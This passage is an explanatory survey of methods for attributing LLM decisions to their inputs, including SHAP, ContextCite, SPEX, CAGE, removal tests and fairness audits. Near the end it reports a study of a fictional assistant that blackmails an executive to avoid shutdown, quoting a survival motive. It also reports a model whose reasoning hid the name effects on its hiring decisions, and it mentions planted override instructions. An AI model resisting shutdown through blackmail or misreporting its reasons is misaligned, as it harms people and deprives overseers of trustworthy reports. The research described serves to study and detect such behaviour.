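where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the file and 0 if it isn't. The constant b is the log-odds with every sentence deleted, and each weight wᵢ becomes the score of sentence i. The fitting procedure, known as LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. It also keeps the cost down. The number of deletions needed grows with the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 shortened versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

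Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. Two collections contained questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third contained news stories to summarise. They checked how far the answer's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on the model's attention, on gradients, on similarity of meaning and on deleting one sentence at a time. When they planted a hostile instruction in the text, such as an order to ignore everything else, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

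These scores concern what caused an answer, not what justifies it. A sentence that states the answer outright could get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training.

### Two rules with the same scores

A different model might use an "either rule", which gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 if the patient has a fever *or* is over 70, and 0.1 if neither is true. Both models give 0.9 for a patient over 70 with a fever. Removing the fever lowers the probability to 0.1 under the both rule, but leaves it at 0.9 under the either rule because being over 70 is enough.

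The Shapley values are identical under the two rules. Under the either rule, the fever adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after age, which again averages to 0.4. Integrated gradients also gives 0.4, because the slope now falls from 0.8 to 0 along the path instead of rising from 0 to 0.8, which leaves its average unchanged. A straight-line fit to the log-odds of all four combinations of the two factors also gives the same weights under each rule. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, and 0.1 has −2.2, so the average log-odds under the both rule are 0 with the fever and −2.2 without it. Under the either rule, they are 2.2 and 0. The fever's weight is the difference between these averages, which is 2.2 under each rule.

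| For the fever, in a patient who also is over 70 | Both rule | Either rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability if it is removed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight in a straight-line fit (log-odds) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Slope at the referral itself | 0.8 | 0 |

Without the fever, the probability would have been either 0.1 or 0.9, and the two scores don't indicate which. A clinician who sees "fever: 0.4" might wrongly expect it to have been 0.5.

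The removal test has a limitation too, since it misses redundancy. Under the either rule, it gives both factors a score of zero, while the Shapley value credits both. Someone with both sets of scores can tell the two rules apart and see that both factors matter.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes far beyond two made-up rules. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline:

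Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is an input drawn from the baseline and E denotes the average. *Linearity* concerns models that merely add up a separate function of each factor, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, each factor must get the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

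Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls with temperature between 38.5 and 39.5 degrees, and has only the scores for one patient at 39 degrees. The auditor may use any procedure at all to turn the scores into a verdict. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct verdict when the output rises, and the sensitivity the same probability when it falls, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

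specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin does just as well, giving 0.5 + 0.5. The same is true of any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as the output responding to temperature and the output ignoring it.

A model with temperature as its only factor shows why. By completeness, the temperature score for a patient at 39 degrees is the model's output at 39 degrees minus its average output over the baseline, which might be the hospital's past referrals. If both are 0.6, the score is 0, even if the output rises steeply around 39 degrees. A second model, whose output is also 0.6 at 39 degrees but falls steeply around it, gets the same score if its outputs at much higher or lower temperatures are adjusted to make its average 0.6. Outputs at those distant temperatures can offset any effect that the outputs near 39 degrees have on the average. Linearity lets the proof repeat this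 construction separately for each of several factors.

The proof assumes that the factor varies continuously, that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes functions that take any shape within that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of modest size meet the last condition. The yes-or-no factors in the fever and age example do not vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover that example, which is only an illustration.

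SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, but meeting them does not help anyone predict how the model responds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, summarises the theorem differently, as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Does it matter for real models?

A theorem about the worst-case model might have little bearing on networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were made up of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and scored the features of 20 examples. They measured each feature's actual effect by moving it alone up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output. They then checked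 whether they could use the scores to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore do badly even on models that weren't built to defeat them.

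Scores can mislead even when the model is very simple. Bilodeau and colleagues considered single-variable functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, any complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the function's slope at least a quarter of the time.

The theorem has limits. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the gradient at the input is a reliable alternative, as the last row of the table above illustrates. A small change doesn't make complete and linear scores reliable, because they still depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline. The theorem also allows for better results if someone knows more about the model than that it is a neural network.

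Günther and colleagues study how much more one must know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the decision alone does not. SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees, which decide by a series of yes-or-no questions, if the trees can be arbitrarily large, but informative if the trees have only a few levels. Plain gradients and counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would have led to a different decision, are uninformative for arbitrary smooth functions but informative for functions that change slowly enough. The results are for tabular data, but they suggest that a single local explanation is generally most useful for simple models, where explanation is least necessary. By the same standard, deleting the note shows exactly what happens without it but nothing about any other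 change.

A defender of the scores can reply that they were never meant to predict changes. Shapley wanted to divide earnings fairly, and because fever and age play identical parts in each rule, a fair division gives them equal shares under both. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution, which breaks one prediction into contributions, from the causal question of how the prediction would respond to an intervention. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes a similar distinction between explaining a prediction relative to a background and explaining the move from one specific input to another.

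The reply defends the formula well, but not how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That is a claim about what would happen without the rule, which a share of the credit does not establish. To find out what would happen, users are better off running the model on the changed input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

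### Compared with what?

Every score also depends on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. If the both rule stays the same but the patient is compared with a feverish 45-year-old instead of a healthy one, the fever is the same in the letter and the baseline, so it gets 0 and age gets the full 0.8. Neither result is wrong. The baseline has the same role as the foil in a contrastive question.

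SHAP usually averages over many baseline inputs, often the training data, so the scores depend on who is in the data. Suppose that half of the hospital's past patients had a fever and a quarter were over 70, independently of each other. Under the both rule, the average output is 0.2, which is 0.7 below this patient's output. SHAP divides that difference between the two factors, giving fever 0.25 and age 0.45. Age scores higher only because fewer past patients were over 70 than had a fever. At a geriatric clinic, the same model and the same letter could produce the opposite order.

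When factors are correlated, the method must also choose how to fill in a factor it leaves out. It can use values from the baseline regardless of the other factors, or only values that are likely given the factors it has kept. In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, the function returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs always agree in the data. If both inputs are 1, the first approach gives scores of 1/2 and 0. The second gives 1/4 and 1/4, so the ignored input gets half the credit, because learning its value reveals the first input. The first approach avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a first input of 0 with a second input of 1. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the factors are independent.

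There is no obvious way to leave out part of a text. ContextCite deletes sentences, while other methods put a placeholder in the gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John, so the resulting score combines the effect of losing that sentence with the effect of changing what the next one means. Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions rule out this second route from the edit to the answer.

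Bilodeau and colleagues found that the baseline also mattered in practice. In their tests, integrated gradients generally did worse with every feature in the baseline set to zero than with every feature set to its minimum. For a new task, they would have had no way to know beforehand which to choose.

### When methods disagree

Because each method makes these choices differently, two methods often rank the factors behind the same decision in different orders. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

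Later work has traced some of the instability to the models. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that age and the number of long-term illnesses carry nearly the same information about urgency. A model that relies mostly on age and one that relies mostly on illnesses can then predict equally well, and chance may determine which one training produces. In simulations with two correlated features of equal effect, their order flipped nearly half the time. When the effects were slightly unequal, the order still flipped 48% of the time under one version of SHAP and 34% under another, although the 34% figure came from a common software package that only approximates the causal version of the score.

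A flip of this kind can be correct. If the hospital's supplier retrains the model, the new version may depend on illnesses where the old one depended on age, and a faithful score should change to reflect that. But a ranking from one trained model describes only that model, and may not be true of patients or of the model's next version.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical requirements one prefers. They sensibly want researchers to report the baseline and other assumptions along with the scores. Many users, however, have a more definite question. A hospital that wants to know which sentences would change the decision if they were missing can test both rankings on new deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this test to compare their fit with the version of the straight-line fit that estimates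 SHAP values. Deleting the sentences that their fit ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those the SHAP version ranked highest, especially when they had used few deletions to fit the scores.

### Scores for combinations

The scores could not separate the both rule from the either rule because they do not represent interactions between factors. A score for the *pair* of factors does separate them. It equals the output with both factors, minus the output with each factor alone, plus the output with neither. This score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 under the both rule and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 under the either rule. A positive score means that the factors' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means that they are at least partly redundant.

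The difficulty is the number of combinations. A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs and more than eight trillion groups of five. Earlier methods for scoring interactions coped with about 20 factors. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reach about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They write the model's output as

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where S is the set of factors left in the text, T runs over all possible groups of factors, and |S∩T| is the number of factors in T that are still in the text. F(T) measures how much the group matters as a combination. For the pair of fever and age it is 0.2 under the both rule and −0.2 under the either rule, while its values for each factor alone are the same under both.

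If nearly all the F(T) are close to zero, finding the large ones is like recovering a short message from a noisy radio signal. Engineers do this with error-correcting codes, which add designed repetition to a message. SPEX uses such a code to choose which words to hide, so a standard decoding algorithm can identify from the model's outputs which combinations matter.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question sets that require combining facts from a text. They hid random parts of the input and measured how well the scores predicted the model's output. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each factor alone. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, whereas SPEX identifies the pair. In a text of 128 sentences, SPEX's top-scoring group of three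 sentences was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine an error by GPT-4o mini, which gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", words from the original puzzle. They cautiously infer that the model may have fitted the familiar version too closely.

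SPEX needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 factors, as Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProxySPEX*. Their method, also called ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on their observation, in two tasks, that when a large group of factors matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. They train a set of decision trees to predict the LLM's output when parts of the input are hidden, then extract the interactions between factors from the trees. They also compared methods using a limited number of runs, by removing the factors that each method ranked highest. ProxySPEX beat a simple linear fit on all four datasets, while SPEX had too little data to beat it on three of them.

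Butler and colleagues report that when SHAP scores are used to predict what a model does with parts of the input hidden, the predictions can be worse than always guessing the average output. This fits the view that Shapley values divide credit and should not be used as forecasts.

An outside assessment, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), praises SPEX for working with any model but notes that researchers have tried it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotators, who marked relevant passages but not which ones had to occur together. Kang and colleagues themselves warn that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and that long lists of interactions may be slow to interpret.

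### Repeated information

Real contexts often contain the same fact several times. A patient's file may mention the fever in the referral, a nurse's note and a letter from another hospital. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a straight-line fit to work badly here, because the answer changes only if every mention is deleted. They suggest setting aside a few of the random deletions and checking whether the fitted formula predicts their effects.

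Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE for contexts of this kind. It gives each part of the context credit only for information that the other parts do not supply:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) / ( Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | C₋ⱼ) + ε ).

Here Cᵢ is one part of the context, such as a document or an instruction, and C₋ᵢ is everything else. T is the model's set of probabilities for the next piece of text. The conditional mutual information I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) measures how much Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about T once C₋ᵢ is known. Dividing by the sum turns the results into shares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

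This score is meant to stop an instruction repeated five times from counting as five times as important, and it does. Sengupta and colleagues introduce the idea with a person asking the way to a café. Two people advise turning left, and the explanation should credit the first and ignore the second, who only repeats the advice. But under their mathematics, two parts that are exact duplicates both score zero. An auditor would wrongly conclude that neither mention of the fever mattered. Removing one factor at a time has the same flaw under the either rule.

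The tests don't show much of an advantage for RISE either. Sengupta and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions about short passages, adding copies and paraphrases that left the answer unchanged. They claim in their abstract that RISE's explanations are significantly more stable than those from deleting parts of the context. Yet the order of the scores was less stable for RISE (a rank correlation of 0.31) than for deletion (0.81) or attention (0.68). They say this is expected, because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies. They also measured how far each method split credit among duplicates, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, better than deletion (0.73) but worse than attention (0.29). In a separate test on 30 prompts with overlapping documents, RISE did far better than attention, but its results were identical to those from deleting one part at a time.

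In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, deletion gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, and a simplified version of RISE gave it almost none. They count this in favour of RISE, since removing the question would disrupt any answer. That is reasonable if the goal is to find which document the answer came from, but a score near zero hides the fact that the answer also depended on the question.

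### Influence that passes through the model's own text

An LLM often writes several sentences before its decision, and the context may affect the decision only through those sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may trace the first sentence to the context and find no source for the second, because the model could have calculated the age from the first sentence.

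Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It starts from any ordinary scoring method and applies it to each sentence the model wrote, scoring both the prompt and the model's earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The total share of prompt sentence i in generated sentence t is then

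Y(t, i) = A(t, i) + Σ_g A(t, g) × Y(g, i),

where A(t, i) is the direct share and g runs over the sentences that the model wrote before t. Walker and Ewetz call the resulting network of shares an attribution graph. Unlike the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, it connects pieces of text and contains nothing from inside the model.

Suppose the LLM first writes "An older patient with a fever is at high risk", with the fever and the age each contributing half of the influence. It then writes "Urgent", with direct shares of 0.8 from its previous sentence, 0.1 from the fever and 0.1 from the relative's note. If we count only direct influence, the fever and the note score 0.1 each and age scores 0. CAGE also divides the previous sentence's 0.8 equally between the fever and age. The fever then scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, age scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the note stays at 0.1.

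Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying scoring methods on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they calculated what fraction of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. For Llama 3 8B with scores based on deletion, the fraction rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so CAGE still missed a good deal. They also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original answer became improbable. CAGE did better in all 40 of these comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 that they report for the two larger models on two other datasets, by 11%. One of the measures for this test, also called RISE, dates from 2018 and is unrelated to Sengupta and colleagues'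 score. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or other methods that fit a formula to deletions.

Because CAGE scales the shares to add up to 1, the prompt always receives full credit, even if the model answered almost entirely from what it had learned in training. ContextCite would give every sentence a low score in that case. CAGE also loses information by setting negative scores to zero, although Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them made the results much worse, because positive and negative influences cancelled out as they passed from sentence to sentence. For example, if the referral also mentions that the patient's symptoms are improving, and this made "urgent" less likely, CAGE gives that sentence no share, just as it would a sentence that the model had ignored.

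## What can be learned by changing the context and running the model again?

An auditor who wants to know what the model would have done without the relative's note can skip the scores, delete the note and run the model again. This wouldn't work with a doctor, who would remember both the note and the first decision. Economists who study discrimination in hiring face the same problem. They send employers fictitious résumés under different names and compare the response rates, which shows how employers behave as a group but not what any one of them would have done with the other name. A model that keeps no memory between runs can decide the same case repeatedly, with one thing changed each time.

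*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes such an experiment on a chatbot that gives medical advice. The researchers used 60 short patient descriptions and checked whether the recommended urgency changed with the patient's race or sex, barriers to care, or details that might anchor the recommendation. They compared each description with altered versions of itself, so differences between patients could not explain a change.

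### The removal test

An LLM's answers vary between runs, so a single run without a piece of information proves little about whether the answer depended on it. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines a removal test that allows for this variation, as a standard for judging what models report about their own answers. The test applies to information that supports a particular answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably X. The model answers once with the information and four times without it, and the test then gives the information one of three labels.

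| Answer with the information | Answers without it that match the supported answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the supported answer | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| Matches the supported answer | 2 of 4 | Unscored |
| Matches the supported answer | 3 or 4 of 4 | Non-influential |
| Does not match it | Any number | Non-influential |

In one example, a user suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*, and the model agrees. Without the suggestion, it answers "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs, so the suggestion was influential. Another user suggests that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model agrees again. It also answers 32 in all four runs without the suggestion, so this suggestion was non-influential.

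"Influential" is narrower here than dependence in general. If the model treated the relative's note as suspect and marked the referral routine for that reason, the decision would depend on the note. The test would still label the note non-influential, because the model did not give the answer that the note supports. The labels also rely on a person or another LLM to judge whether two answers match. For a question about a Burt Bacharach song, the user suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model said "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The LLM judging the matches treated these as different answers, so the suggestion was labelled influential even though the model gave much the same answer without it.

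Zhou and colleagues estimate that 97–98% of the labels on quiz questions would stay the same if the model produced four new answers, and only about 1–6% of user suggestions ended up unscored. This is probably because a model has usually either learned the answer to a quiz question or not learned it. A decision about a hospital referral can be much closer to the borderline, so its labels may be less stable.

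### When the decision varies from run to run

Suppose the hospital's model is an LLM that marks a referral urgent in 18 of 20 runs with the relative's note and in 11 of 20 runs without it. If 11 in 20 is the true rate without the note, four runs are too few for the removal test to label the note reliably. After an "urgent" answer with the note, the test would classify the note as influential 24% of the time and non-influential 39% of the time, and would leave it unscored 37% of the time. In a case like this, it is better for the auditor to report the rates themselves.

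The rates are 0.90 and 0.55, so the note raises the estimated chance of an urgent mark by 0.35. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.13,

and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a rough 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.60. The note very likely makes an urgent mark more probable, but the effect could be modest or very large. With 200 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.27 to 0.43.

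The model marked this patient urgent on Tuesday, with the note in the letter. The hospital may care most about whether it would have done so without the note, and more runs will not settle that. We can treat the rates as exact and imagine 100 pairs of runs, one with the note and one without, where both runs in a pair use the same random draws. The run with the note gives "urgent" in 90 pairs, and the run without it does in 55. These totals do not determine how the results are paired. The two extreme possibilities are as follows.

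| Of 100 pairs | The note never prevents an urgent mark | The note prevents as many as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent with or without the note | 55 | 45 |
| Urgent only with the note | 35 | 45 |
| Urgent only without the note | 0 | 10 |
| Routine with or without the note | 10 | 0 |
| Share of the 90 urgent marks that needed the note | 35/90 = 0.39 | 45/90 = 0.50 |

The chance that the note was needed for a given urgent mark therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.50. If the auditor assumes that a worried relative never makes the model less likely to answer "urgent", the chance is 0.39. Uncertainty about the two rates widens the range.

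Using the same random numbers for both runs would produce a pairing, but that pairing would partly reflect how a programmer chose to turn random numbers into words, and not just how the network responds to the note. Two procedures that give every word the same probability can still pair the runs differently. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, like the earlier one whose score fell from 0.62 to 0.41, a single run without the note shows what would have happened.

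### The smallest change that flips the decision

A removal test starts from a factor the auditor has chosen. The auditor can also start from the outcome and search for a change that would have altered it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call the result a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted these explanations to help people understand, contest or change a decision without following the model's internal logic.

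The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find it for an input x, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises altered inputs that miss the desired output, and the second penalises large alterations. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

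The explanation then depends on how the size of a change is measured. Suppose the referral would become routine if either the temperature were half a degree lower or the patient were five years younger. In raw units, 0.5 is less than 5, so the explanation would be the temperature change. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. If that is 0.5 degrees for temperature and 15 years for age, the scaled changes are 1 and 0.33, so the explanation would be the age change.

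They show the same effect in a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race, which the data record only as 0 for white and 1 for black. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. The researchers searched for changes that would have made the prediction average. With a plain distance measure, the search returned a race of −0.3. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it returned a white student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the scaled distance, it returned a white student with an exam score of 33.5 and a grade average still at 3.3.

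A search for small changes that alter a model's decision can find inputs that could not exist, and the model's response to them is poor evidence about real cases. Image classifiers are the extreme example, since an alteration that a person can barely see may change the label completely, apparently because the altered picture lies just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether an altered input is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

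Several small, realistic changes to the input may each flip the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of these changes, since the closest one may involve something they cannot alter. Even a varied set is an incomplete account of what the decision depended on. In the law school example, the explanations for black students included a change of race, which shows that the model used race. The explanations for white students changed only the exam score, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

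Because the search may change several features at once, it can detect redundant factors that removing one factor at a time would miss, such as a fever and an age over 70 that would each be enough for an urgent mark.

### Changing the name on a résumé

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used paired inputs to study hiring decisions. They gave LLMs real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. The versions of a résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman). Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

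In a simple version of the task, which followed earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across models and settings the gaps reached 12 points, and whenever one appeared it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gap stayed about the same size when they deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page, so those passages did not explain it.

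The gaps also appeared and disappeared in ways that were hard to predict. When the prompt included the description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to write a short justification first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

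These are interactions between the name and the rest of the prompt, so the result of any removal test holds only for the context in which the auditor ran it. A hospital that tests its referral model on shortened letters, or without the instructions it normally uses, may wrongly conclude that the note has no effect on real patients' referrals.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes longer reasoning, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Its decision differed between the two versions of 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair describing the same military career, it judged the skills of "Tamika Williams" transferable and recommended an interview,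 but rejected "Todd Baker", citing his lack of experience at a modern technology company.

If the model's answers vary, changing the name may flip a decision by chance, so a single flip does not prove that the name decided that candidate's case. Karvonen and Marks therefore use McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of flips in the two directions. Suppose that out of 1,000 résumés, 90 get an interview only under the first name and 30 only under the second. Chance alone would produce about as many flips one way as the other, so the imbalance is strong evidence that names matter, but it does not identify which of the 90 candidates got an interview because of the name.

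Many factors are harder to swap than a name. To see whether models infer race from other details, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. They compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. Some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. But a college also suggests prestige and academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, so this edit violates Woodward and Hitchcock's condition that an intervention should affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges roughly by region and standing, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

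Zhou and colleagues point out that deleting a user's suggestion leaves the task intact, but deleting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation history or the result of a search that an AI agent ran partway through its work may change the task. Running the model separately for each piece of information also takes a lot of computation, and pieces that matter only together require runs for each combination.

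### Factors that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks looked for effects of race and gender because people already suspected them. An auditor who doesn't think of the relative's note won't test the effect of deleting it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) have an LLM read 30 of the inputs, propose factors that might affect the decisions, and write instructions for adding each factor to an application or removing it. Software then produces two versions of each application and runs the model under test on both.

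Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the threshold for each is 0.001. They test on a small sample first and drop factors unlikely to reach significance. They also drop any factor that appears as a reason in the model's output in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, because they are looking for unstated influences.

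When applied to seven models deciding on job interviews, loans and university admissions, the method found effects of gender and race in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks had. It also found effects of factors that earlier manual studies had not covered, including English proficiency and the formality of the writing. One model, QwQ-32B, was 4 percentage points more likely to interview candidates with stronger Spanish. The effects were mostly small, and for a third of them the 95% interval included zero, so some may not be real.

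A second LLM discards factors whose machine-made edits change more than they should, but some odd inputs get through. In one loan application, an added sentence gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unlikely. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected another that differed only in the sentence about religion. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. The measured effect also depends on how an edit expresses a factor. To vary gender, some edits changed the pronouns, others turned "Neil" into "Neila", and others added phrases such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4 favored women by 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on the edit.

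The LLM that proposes the factors is given the applications but not the decisions, so it suggests factors that might plausibly matter. This covers more possibilities than one person would guess, but the model being studied may also respond to something that neither a person nor another LLM would think relevant, such as the order of two paragraphs.

### Deleting steps from the reasoning

When an LLM writes out its reasoning before it decides, that text becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and an investigator can edit it too. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a method called AttriCoT that deletes one sentence at a time, from the question or the reasoning, and leaves the rest as it was. It then measures how probable the model finds each later sentence. From these measurements it fits a straight-line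 formula like ContextCite's, but a separate one for the log probability of every sentence t the model wrote:

log P(t) ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ × Iₛ + Σᵣ βᵣₜ × Iᵣ.

Here s ranges over the sentences of the question and r over the reasoning sentences before t. As in ContextCite, each I is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is deleted, the weights α and β are the scores, and γₜ is a constant. Because the model only processes the edited text without generating anything new, one pass per deleted sentence is enough to score its effect on every later sentence.

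Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. For each sentence the model wrote, they deleted the earlier sentences that a method scored highest and measured how far the later sentence's probability fell. Deleting AttriCoT's top-scored sentences caused a larger fall than deleting those of Thought Anchors, the closest earlier method, in 19 of 20 comparisons. Asking an LLM to rank the sentences worked much worse. However, the comparison favors AttriCoT because it scores sentences by the same kind of fall in probability that the test measures, whereas Thought Anchors uses changes in the model's probabilities across all possible next pieces of text.

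The scores also suggest when models rely on the question. The question's influence was high at the start of the reasoning, declined, and then rose again somewhere between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but have not yet confirmed this.

Suppose the hospital's LLM writes "The family says she is getting worse", then "She is at high risk", then "Urgent". Deleting the first sentence may make the second less probable but hardly affect "Urgent", because the second sentence is still there. AttriCoT does not show what the model would have written instead of the second sentence, or whether the new text would also have led to "Urgent". Like other methods that delete one piece at a time, it can also miss points that the text repeats.

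### Letting the model continue

The alternative is resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off at some point and having the model write the rest again many times. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is necessary because a single piece of reasoning is only one of many the model might have produced. The paper measures a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the model writes that sentence with the outcomes when it writes something different in its place.

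Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down at five o'clock. Models sometimes respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often includes sentences that read like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each of four open models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence.

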